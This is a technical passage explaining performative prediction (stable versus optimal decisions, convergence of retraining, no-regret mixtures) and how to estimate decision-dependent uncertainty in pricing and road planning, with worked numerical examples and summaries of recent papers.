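The stable forecast is correct, while the optimal forecast is wrong by almost seven percentage points. The optimal forecast still has a lower average error, because it makes heads more likely and so makes the result easier to predict. The stable model is the better choice here for anyone who wants correct probabilities.

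Optimal and stable decisions can also coincide. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) describe a service that forecasts the travel time on a route. A forecast of a quick trip attracts drivers and slows the traffic. Suppose the trip usually takes 30 minutes, rain adds 15, and every minute the forecast goes above 30 shortens the trip by half a minute. On a rainy day the stable forecast is 40 minutes, because the trip then takes 30 + 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 40. This forecast has no error, so it is also optimal. In the coin example, even a correct forecast leaves some error, which a model can reduce by influencing the coin.

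### When repetition converges

Perdomo and colleagues give a condition under which retraining converges. It uses three numbers:

- **Sensitivity, ε:** the most that the distribution can move, in Wasserstein distance, when θ changes by one unit.
- **Smoothness, β:** the most that the slope of the loss in θ can change when ξ or θ changes by one unit.
- **Curvature, γ:** the least curvature that the loss has in θ. A loss with γ above zero is called strongly convex.

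If εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable point, and repeated retraining converges to it from any start. When the parameters of two models differ by a distance d, the distributions they produce differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the expected loss under those distributions differ by at most βεd. With curvature γ, this difference moves the minimum by at most βεd/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most εβ/γ. If one of them is stable, retraining leaves it unchanged, so the other converges to it.

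In the output example the loss is θ²/2 − θξ, where ξ is the price. Its slope in θ is θ − ξ, so β and γ are both 1, and ε is the size of the change in average price per unit of output. With the original price formula the ratio is 0.5, which matches the table, where the firm's distance from 2/3 halved each round. With the price formula 1 − 1.2θ the ratio is 1.2, so the condition fails.

Perdomo and colleagues show that repetition can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is missing. The need for curvature is perhaps the least obvious. Suppose a firm with a capacity of 1 has a constant cost per unit and earns an average margin of 0.05 − 0.1θ, where θ is its output. Output hardly affects the margin, but the firm's best reply is to produce at full capacity whenever the margin is positive and nothing whenever it is negative, so it alternates between the two indefinitely. If marginal cost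 rose with output, the firm would adjust its output in proportion to the margin.

A stable point can exist even if repetition doesn't find it. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the question of existence to 1954. That year, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, asked whether a published forecast could come true despite influencing the outcome. They found that such a forecast exists if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. Suppose a polling company forecasts a candidate's share of the vote. The true share can't be below a forecast of 0 per cent or above a forecast of 100 per cent, so the two must be equal for some forecast from 0 to 100 per cent.

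Continuity fails when someone acts on a cut-off. Suppose a school gives extra help to pupils whose forecast chance of graduating is below 1/2, and pupils graduate if and only if they get help. A forecast of 1 leads to no help and no graduates, so retraining changes it to 0. All the pupils then get help and graduate, so retraining changes the forecast back to 1. This example, adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, has no stable point. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 1/2, at which nobody gets help and nobody graduates. "Optimal" refers only to the chosen loss, and a school would presumably want a different one.

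### How far apart the two can be

If the loss changes by at most L when ξ changes by one unit, Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimum. Stable points are therefore close to optimal ones when the response is weak. Suppose the firm's output can be at most 1, so that L is 1, and the price averages 1 − 0.05θ. The stable output is 0.952 and the optimal output is 0.909, so the distance between them is 0.043, compared with a bound of 0.1. The stable profit is only about 0.2 per cent lower than the optimal profit. With the original price of 1 − 0.5θ, the bound is 1, which is the whole range of possible outputs, so it does not narrow down where the optimum lies.

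Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable point can even be the worst decision available. Their example has the same form as the output problem, but the price rises with output. Suppose a messaging service is worth more to each user the more users it has, so that the average price is 0.8θ. The profit is 0.8θ² − θ²/2 = 0.3θ², which is highest at the full capacity of 1. A firm that starts there sees a price of 0.8 and cuts its output to 0.8. The price then falls to 0.64 and the firm cuts again. Output and profit both converge to zero, where producing nothing is the best reply to a price of zero. The convergence condition holds because the ratio εβ/γ is 0.8, so the firm is certain to reach this worst outcome.

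Miller and colleagues also asked when the expected loss is convex if it includes the effect of θ on the distribution, since convexity makes the optimum much easier to find. Under an additional condition on how the distributions mix, they guarantee convexity if εβ/γ is at most 1/2, half the limit for retraining. Some problems are convex however strong the response is. With a price of 1 − 1.2θ, for example, the profit is θ − 1.7θ², which has a single peak. Repetition can therefore diverge even when the optimum is easy to find. On other problems, it can converge to the worst possible decision.

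### Learning from one observation at a time

Exact retraining requires the whole distribution P(θ) in every round, but a firm sees only individual sales. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues gave the first convergence guarantees for the stochastic gradient method in this setting. After each observation, the method takes a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss on that observation. It converges to the stable point if εβ/γ is below 1 and the steps shrink at a suitable rate.

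A "greedy" planner puts every update to the model into use at once, while a "lazy" one makes many updates before changing the model in use. The lazy planner needs more data but changes the model in use less often, which matters when each change is expensive. In one set of experiments, greedy deployment generally did better when the model had little influence on the data, and lazy deployment when it had more.

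Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, explain why methods designed for fixed distributions still work when the distribution depends on the decision. If the data always came from the distribution at the stable point, a standard algorithm would find that point. The data actually come from the distribution at the current decision, which introduces an error into each step. The error is at most proportional to the distance from the stable point, so it fades as the algorithm gets closer. When εβ/γ is below 1 and there are no constraints, the error in the average gradient is also smaller than the gradient itself, so on average the steps don't point the wrong way. They apply this argument to a family of methods, including accelerated ones, though some need the distribution to respond more weakly to the decision.

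Smaller steps can lead to a stable decision even when full repetition diverges. If the firm facing a price of 1 − 1.2θ moves only halfway to its best reply each time, its distance from the stable output shrinks by a factor of ten per round. Moving halfway is an instance of the proximal point method, which adds a penalty for moving away from the current decision. In a simulation by Drusvyatskiy and Xiao, in which people adjusted their data to get a better classification, repeated minimisation oscillated wildly, while the proximal point method with a large enough penalty settled. Smaller steps work for the firm because higher output lowers the price, which reduces the firm's best output in the next round. If each unit of output instead raised the price by 1.2, any move away from the stable output would lead the firm to move further in the same direction, however small its steps.

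In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) handles strong feedback by penalising the size of the prediction. In his basic model, the average outcome is b times the prediction plus a term that doesn't depend on the model. Retraining with a penalty of δ converges if and only if b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With this penalty, the firm acts as if its costs were (1 + δ)θ²/2. If δ = 0.5 and the price is 1 − 1.2θ, its output converges to 0.370, which is neither stable nor optimal in the original problem. The profit there is 0.137, compared with 0.103 at the stable output. With δ = 1.2 the firm would converge to the optimal output, but it has to know the slope of the price to choose that penalty.

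Hardt also shows that three successive models from this process are enough to calculate b and the stable point. The firm's outputs of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.52 changed by −0.1 and then by 0.12, a ratio of −1.2. From this the firm can calculate the stable output of 0.455 without further rounds. It can also calculate the optimal output of 0.294, so it would have little reason to stop at the stable one. The method works only if the response is linear and constant over time.

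### Stability without limits on the response

When the ratio exceeds 1, even a planner who knows exactly how the data respond may be unable to compute a stable point. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete for ratios only slightly above 1, if the required precision is correspondingly high. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. A solution always exists, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one.

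The problem remains hard even when the loss is quadratic and the response is linear, as in the output example, but with many decisions instead of one. If outputs had no limits, a firm with hundreds of products that affect each other's prices could find its stable outputs by solving a system of linear equations. With limits, it also has to work out which outputs should be at their minimum or maximum.

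A planner can avoid this difficulty by choosing among several decisions at random. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, study mixtures, in which the planner draws a model at random from a list each time. A mixture is stable if no single model has a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

Farina and Perdomo's result concerns online algorithms, which choose a model in each round and then see the data. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model on the same data. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round shrinks to zero whatever the data are, even if an opponent picks them after seeing the model. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a planner runs any such algorithm and then draws at random from all the models it produced, the mixture is stable to within the average regret. They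 assume the losses are bounded but place no restriction on how the data respond to the model.

The proof is short because the definition of a stable mixture is close to the definition of no regret. The main difference is that regret is measured on the data the planner happened to see, while stability is measured on averages. The errors from this difference cancel out in expectation. Ordinary gradient descent has no regret if the loss is convex. Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest, also has no regret if the loss is strongly convex.

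In the school example, suppose the model's first forecast is 0 and each later forecast is the average of all past outcomes. Its forecasts are then 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7. They continue to alternate between 1/2 and values just below it, so about half the pupils get help and graduate. No constant forecast would have a noticeably lower error on these outcomes. Averaging also helps the firm facing a price of 1 − 1.2θ. If it starts at an output of 1 and then responds to the average of all past prices, its next outputs are 0, 0.4, 0.44 and 0.448. These approach the stable output, which the firm could not reach by responding to the latest price.

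Putting a new model into use can be expensive, and the number of models this approach needs grows as a power of the required precision. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce that number to roughly d × log(1/a) for a convex loss, where d is the number of parameters and a is the permitted error. Making the error ten times smaller then adds a fixed number of models instead of multiplying the total. They also show that if εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the models in the mixture their method finds gives a single stable model, so the planner doesn't have to randomise.

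These results remove the obstacles to reaching stability, but they don't make stability more valuable. A single stable decision counts as a stable mixture, so the messaging service that produces nothing still qualifies.

### What each concept asks of the planner

Stability is easy to check because the firm needs data only from its current output. The firm producing 2/3 sees an average price of 2/3 and calculates that its best output at that price is 2/3. For the same reason, nothing in its records suggests that it could earn more. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own views confirmed and can't tell whether those views would hold up elsewhere.

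To show that a decision is optimal, a planner has to know what would happen under every other decision. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that this usually requires exploring the whole range of responses, even if the response is smooth. Standard gradient methods don't help, because they estimate only the decision's direct effect. *Stochastic Non-Smooth Non-Convex Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2026) explains that the rest depends on how the unknown distribution changes, which ordinary gradient samples don't reveal. Its method therefore searches for good decisions by comparing observed losses.

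The firm could do this by trying an output of 0.6, where its expected profit is 0.24 instead of 0.222. If the price varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.1, the firm would need about 100 periods at each output before the difference in average profit was twice its standard error. A shop might manage that, but a bank would find it much harder because its customers may take years to change their finances in response to a new lending rule, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note.

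Some of the gain from optimality may also come at other people's expense. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the improvement from a new model into learning (doing better on the current distribution) and steering (moving the distribution to a more favourable one). When the firm cuts its output from 2/3 to 1/2, its profit at the old price would fall from 0.222 to 0.208, but the price rises from 0.667 to 0.75, which adds 0.042. The whole gain comes from steering, and customers pay for it through the higher price. When a council reinforces a road, the gain also comes from steering, but the public benefits. Whether a planner ought to use its influence depends on whose interests the objective leaves out.

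A planner who does want the optimum needs an estimate of the response, but a rough one can be enough. Suppose the firm knows that the price would be 1 at zero output but has to guess how fast it falls. If its guess is between half and twice the true slope of 0.5, the output it chooses earns more than the stable one. If it guesses a slope of 2, it produces only 0.2, earns 0.16, and would have done better taking the price as given.

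## Estimating how uncertainty responds to decisions

A planner can base an uncertainty set U(x) or a distribution P(x) on engineering knowledge, experiments, or records of past decisions and their outcomes.

Engineering knowledge is most reliable when the decision itself enforces a limit on the uncertain quantity. If an operator caps a wind farm's output at 50 units, the network won't receive more than that from it. The effect of strengthening a road against floods is less certain, because it depends on the soil, the workmanship and the flood. Engineers can only estimate it, by testing materials or studying similar roads.

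Limits are especially hard to estimate from records. Suppose a road's delay in a flood is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. The longest delay in n floods then averages n/(n + 1) of that maximum, which is 80 per cent after four floods. A council that compares the longest delay on a road that has had four floods since it was strengthened with the longest on a road that has decades of records could therefore see a reduction of nearly 20 per cent even if the strengthening had no effect.

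### Prices that followed demand

Records of past decisions can mislead in a different way. Suppose the shop's average demand at price p is 100 − 2p on ordinary days and 106 − 2p on festival days, which are equally common. The manager expects more customers at festivals and has therefore always charged 25 on those days and 20 on the others. The shop sells 60 units on an average ordinary day and 56 on an average festival day.

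An analyst who sees only prices and sales finds that demand was 4 units lower when the price was 5 higher. The fitted demand line is 76 − 0.8p, which gives a maximum revenue of 1,805 a day at a price of 47.5. At that price, the shop would actually sell an average of 8 units a day and earn 380, compared with 1,300 under the manager's old prices.

The festival is a confounder, something that affects both the decision and the outcome. A million days of such records would still give a slope of −0.8. Recording which days had festivals wouldn't be enough to correct it, because the price never varied among festival days or among ordinary days. If the manager sometimes forgot to raise the price for a festival, the shop would sell 66 units on average on those days. Comparing this with the 56 units sold at the usual festival price of 25 gives the correct slope of −2.

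*Pricing Engine* (2018), which describes software for estimating the effects of prices, recommends listing the information that managers used when they changed prices, such as holidays and competitors' actions. Anything on the list that could affect demand independently of price is a potential confounder. *Machine Learning based Framework for Robust Price-Sensitivity Estimation* (2022), a study of airline pricing, first predicts both price and demand from the other recorded data, then estimates how deviations from the two predictions are related. In the shop's records, this method would use a festival day when the price was unusually low for a festival, but not the usual difference between festival and ordinary days. The study also warns that complex models fitted directly to past sales generally can't predict demand at prices outside the recorded range. The price of 47.5 is far outside the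 shop's range of 20 to 25.

Past prices may also vary too little to show how price affects demand, so *Price Optimization Combining Conjoint Data and Purchase History* (2023) adds conjoint studies, experiments in which people choose between hypothetical offers. Its estimates still depend on every important confounder being recorded and on customers' behaviour staying the same over time.

Confounding can also hide a real benefit. If a council strengthens the roads that flood worst, the strengthened roads may still have longer delays than the others, and the work will look useless.

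Bertsimas and Kallus (2016), in *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization*, show that the same records can support opposite decisions. In their example, a campus shop buys hooded tops for $19 and has sold them at $20 on half of all days and $28 on the rest. It sold an average of 1.11 a day at the lower price and 0.11 at the higher one. Two consultants build models that reproduce these records exactly:

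| Model | Expected daily profit at $20 | Expected daily profit at $28 | Best price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days at the two prices were alike | 1.11 | 1.00 | $20 |
| Days at $20 would have had higher demand at $28 | 1.07 | 1.36 | $28 |

Further analysis of these records cannot settle which model is right, because nobody observed what the shop would have sold each day at the other price.

Bertsimas and Kallus point out that a model fitted to such records can be wrong about demand and still lead to a good price, and only the profit at that price matters. They tested this on records of loan offers and customers' responses. In some settings but not others, simple prediction led to interest rates that were detectably worse than the best available. A method that corrected for confounding recovered 36 to 70 per cent of the profit lost through simple prediction, assuming that the records contained the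 information needed for the correction.

### If strengthening works less well than expected

The road network of Nohadani and Sharma shows what an overestimate can cost. The best plan strengthens C-B and takes the route A-E-C-B, on the assumption that the work reduces C-B's largest deviation by 80 per cent. Let r be the true reduction as a fraction. The worst case puts as much of the uncertainty budget as possible on C-B and the rest on E-C, so the length is

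95.3 + 32(1 − r) + 8r = 127.3 − 24r

With r = 0.8, this gives the planned worst case of 108.1. If the reduction is only 40 per cent, the worst case is 117.7, above the 110.15 of the standard robust route, A-E-F-G-H-B. The plan is better than that route only if the reduction exceeds about 71.5 per cent when strengthening is free, or about 75.6 per cent when it costs 1.

Relying on the estimate lowers the worst case by 2.05 if the estimate is correct, but raises it by 7.55 if the true reduction is 40 per cent. If these were the only two possibilities, a planner would have to be about 79 per cent sure of the larger reduction to expect a lower worst case on average.

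### Scenarios that move with the decision

When records are available, a planner can fit the response by regression and use the fitting errors to represent the remaining uncertainty. Zhu, Yu and Bayraksan (2024), in *Residuals-Based Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, start with past decisions, the conditions at the time (such as the season) and the outcomes. Their method has four steps:

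1. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the decision and the conditions.
2. For each record, calculate the residual, which is the actual outcome minus the predicted one.
3. For any new decision, add every residual to the prediction to get a set of equally likely scenarios.
4. Build an ambiguity set of all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance of these scenarios, and choose the decision with the best worst-case expected cost.

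If the shop's fitted demand at price p is 100 − 2p and the residuals are −5, 0 and 5, the scenarios are 55, 60 and 65 at a price of 20, and 45, 50 and 55 at a price of 25. Every record contributes to the scenarios at every price, including prices the shop has never charged.

The radius of the ambiguity set has one part for error in the regression and one for the limited number of records. With a suitable radius, there is at least a specified probability, such as 95 per cent, that the true expected cost of the chosen decision is no higher than the cost the model calculates. As the number of records grows, the decision approaches the true optimum.

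These guarantees require the regression to be accurate for every decision considered, and the error in the outcome to be independent of the decision and the conditions. If the festivals are missing from the shop's records, they become part of the error, which is then larger on days with a high price. The fitted line of 76 − 0.8p passes through the average demand at both past prices, so the problem does not show in the residuals. At a price of 47.5, the line is 30 units too high, and an ambiguity set with a radius below 30 would exclude the true distribution. If the regression has the wrong form, such as a straight line for a curved response, the results hold only relative to the best approximation that form allows.

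Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a firm that sets one price and produces goods at two warehouses for three customer sites. They generated five data sets for each of several sizes, from 100 to 400 records. A version that ignored the effect of price on demand raised the price without limit, so the firm sold and earned nothing. The decision-dependent versions earned a profit, and adding the ambiguity set improved their results on new data. The comparison with the first version is extreme, since no manager would believe that demand is the same at every price.

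Neural networks failed in many of the runs. They sometimes predicted positive demand however high the price, so these models also raised the price without limit. Zhu and colleagues chose the radius from the values 1, 10, 50 and 100 by testing each on records left out of the fit. This is practical, but it does not ensure that the theoretical guarantee holds with its stated probability.

### Fitting a response of unknown shape

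A straight line is a poor model if demand hardly changes up to a certain price and then collapses. Sun and Yu (2026) use the same kind of records and residual scenarios in *Contextual Stochastic Optimization with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty via Nonparametric Learning*, but fit the response with nearest-neighbour regression, regression trees and neural networks, which don't fix its shape in advance. Nearest-neighbour regression averages the outcomes of the most similar records. A regression tree divides the combinations of decisions and conditions into boxes and predicts one value for each box.

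Because the prediction depends on the decision, the optimisation problem has to contain the fitted model. Sun and Yu express each model with binary variables that indicate which records are nearest, which box contains the decision, or which neurons are active. They minimise the average cost over the scenarios and do not use an ambiguity set.

They guarantee that the chosen decision and its calculated cost approach the true optimum as the number of records grows. This requires the fitted response to approach the true one at every decision and under all conditions, so the past decisions must cover the range the planner is choosing from. The guarantee doesn't cover how good the decision is with a given number of records.

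In one experiment, a retailer chooses a price up to 20 and an order quantity after seeing the day's temperature. Demand falls slowly at low prices and steeply around a price of 10, then levels off near zero. The table shows average profits on new data.

| Demand model | Profit, 600 records | Profit, 1,200 records | Solution time, 1,200 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 49,499 | 49,188 | 100 s |
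| Nearest neighbours | 53,384 | 50,876 | 7,646 s |
| Tree | 49,146 | 52,216 | 7 s |
| Neural network | 54,958 | 55,133 | 104 s |

With 1,200 records, prices set using the neural network earned 12 per cent more than prices set using the straight line. More records did not improve the straight line's results because its shape was wrong. The neural network also did not lead to the runaway prices of the previous experiment, since no price could exceed 20.

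The records in both experiments were unusually favourable. The researchers drew past prices at random, independently of the conditions and the errors, so there was no confounding. In Sun and Yu's data, half of the past prices were below about 10, and the most profitable price is about 8.7, so the planner had many records near the optimum. A shop whose manager has always set prices sensibly would have less informative data.

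### Choosing where to sample

With a simulator, the planner can decide which decisions to observe. Kurbucz (2026), in *Adaptive Conditional Residual Sampling for Spectral Risk Optimisation under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, studies a planner who minimises the expected cost plus a multiple of the average cost in the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. The inputs are the cost function, the simulator and a fixed number of simulator draws. The method works as follows:

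1. Take one draw at each of many decisions spread over the whole range.
2. Fit how the average and the spread of the uncertain quantities change with the decision, and use the rescaled residuals as scenarios for every decision.
3. Search the fitted model for several promising decisions, take more draws near the best of them, and fit the model again.
4. Compare the candidates on the simulator with the same random inputs, then use most of the remaining draws to improve the leading candidates in small steps.

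Reusing the residuals helps with rare outcomes. A thousand draws give 50 scenarios in the worst 5 per cent at every decision. With six decision variables, a method that used only draws from a neighbourhood covering half the range of each variable would have about 16 of the thousand, and on average fewer than one of these would be in the worst 5 per cent.

Kurbucz proves a bound for the decision that is best in the fitted model. Let ε be the largest Wasserstein distance, over all decisions, between the fitted and true distributions, and let L be the most that the cost can change when the uncertain quantity changes by one unit. Most of Kurbucz's experiments put a weight of 0.7 on the worst outcomes, and with that weight the decision costs at most 30Lε more than the optimum. The bound shrinks to zero if the fit becomes exact, which can happen only if the decision affects just the average and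 the spread of the (possibly log-transformed) uncertain quantities. There is no such bound for the method as a whole.

The main experiment scored decisions on 60 random problems, with 0 for the best known decision and 100 for the average of random decisions. The method's mean score was 11.8, compared with 22.3 to 42.3 for five alternatives. It scored 24.5 on problems with 2,000 draws and 0.7 on those with 10,000. The median score was 23.9 for the best decision in the fitted model, 21.0 after comparing the candidates on the simulator and 0.5 after the final improvement. The fitted model therefore provided a good starting point, but most of the accuracy came from further simulation.

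On three problems that Kurbucz set aside before testing, the method had a mean score of 13.5, the same as a simpler approach that makes small improvements from random starting points. With only 2,000 draws, the simpler approach did better on two of the three problems.

All these results depend on the simulator being accurate. If a road network simulator is programmed so that strengthening reduces deviations by 80 per cent, but the real figure is 40 per cent, every draw will reflect the error and more sampling will not reveal it.

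### When a cautious fixed set is safer

When the available decisions can only shrink the uncertainty set, there is a strong argument that a fixed set is safer than a badly estimated response, since the standard robust approach needs no estimate of what strengthening does. The argument doesn't apply to decisions that enlarge the set, because today's set may then be too small. It also doesn't apply to the shop, where ignoring the effect of price leads to absurd prices.

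A planner who is unsure how uncertainty responds to decisions can make the plan robust to that response as well. Suppose strengthening is free, and the planner knows only that it reduces a road's largest deviation by between 60 and 90 per cent. The table compares the C-B plan with one that takes the standard robust route and strengthens that route's longest road, G-H.

| True reduction | Strengthen C-B | Strengthen G-H | No strengthening |
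|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 105.7 | 109.03 | 110.15 |
| 80% | 108.1 | 109.15 | 110.15 |
| 60% | 112.9 | 109.4 | 110.15 |
| 40% | 117.7 | 109.65 | 110.15 |
| 0% | 127.3 | 110.15 | 110.15 |

If the reduction may be as low as 60 per cent, the planner should strengthen G-H, which guarantees 109.4. This plan is never worse than leaving the roads alone, even if the work has no effect. The planner still gains from modelling the response, even without a precise estimate.

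In pricing, the response is a whole demand curve. Rahimian and Mehrotra describe a 2019 model by Hu and colleagues that guards against many possible curves, all of which fall as the price rises. In a simple version, a shop has always charged 20 and sold 60 units on average, and it believes that each increase of 1 in the price would lose between 1 and 2.5 sales. It can guarantee the most revenue, 1,210, by charging 22. If the loss could be as high as 4 sales, the shop should stay at 20, where it earns 1,200.

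Trial decisions can narrow such a range. If the shop chooses between two prices at random each day, festivals will on average be equally common at both, which removes the confounding. Suppose daily demand has a standard deviation of 5. To estimate the slope with a standard error of 0.25, the shop needs 32 days at each price if the prices are 20 and 25, but 800 days at each if they are 20 and 21. Smaller price changes are less risky but require a much longer trial.

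Trials are harder with roads, because strengthening is expensive and severe floods are rare. But a planner may be able to strengthen C-B, have engineers assess the result, and only then choose the route. If the result is disappointing, A-E-F-G-H-B is still available at 110.15, so the planner loses only the money spent on the work.

Zeng and Wang acknowledge that planners who can't accurately observe how decisions and uncertainty interact may choose the wrong uncertainty set, and they argue that exact algorithms are critical for checking and refining such sets. If an approximate method gives a poor plan, the planner can't tell whether the set or the solver caused it. In Sun and Yu's nearest-neighbour results, for example, profit fell when the number of records rose from 1,000 to 1,200, but the solver had finished only three of the five larger problems within three hours, so the demand model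 may not have caused the fall.

Solving the problem exactly removes this doubt but can't correct the set, and it may even favour decisions that look good because of errors in the fitted response. Sun and Yu note that when several past records are equally close to a new decision, their nearest-neighbour model uses whichever ones make that decision look best.
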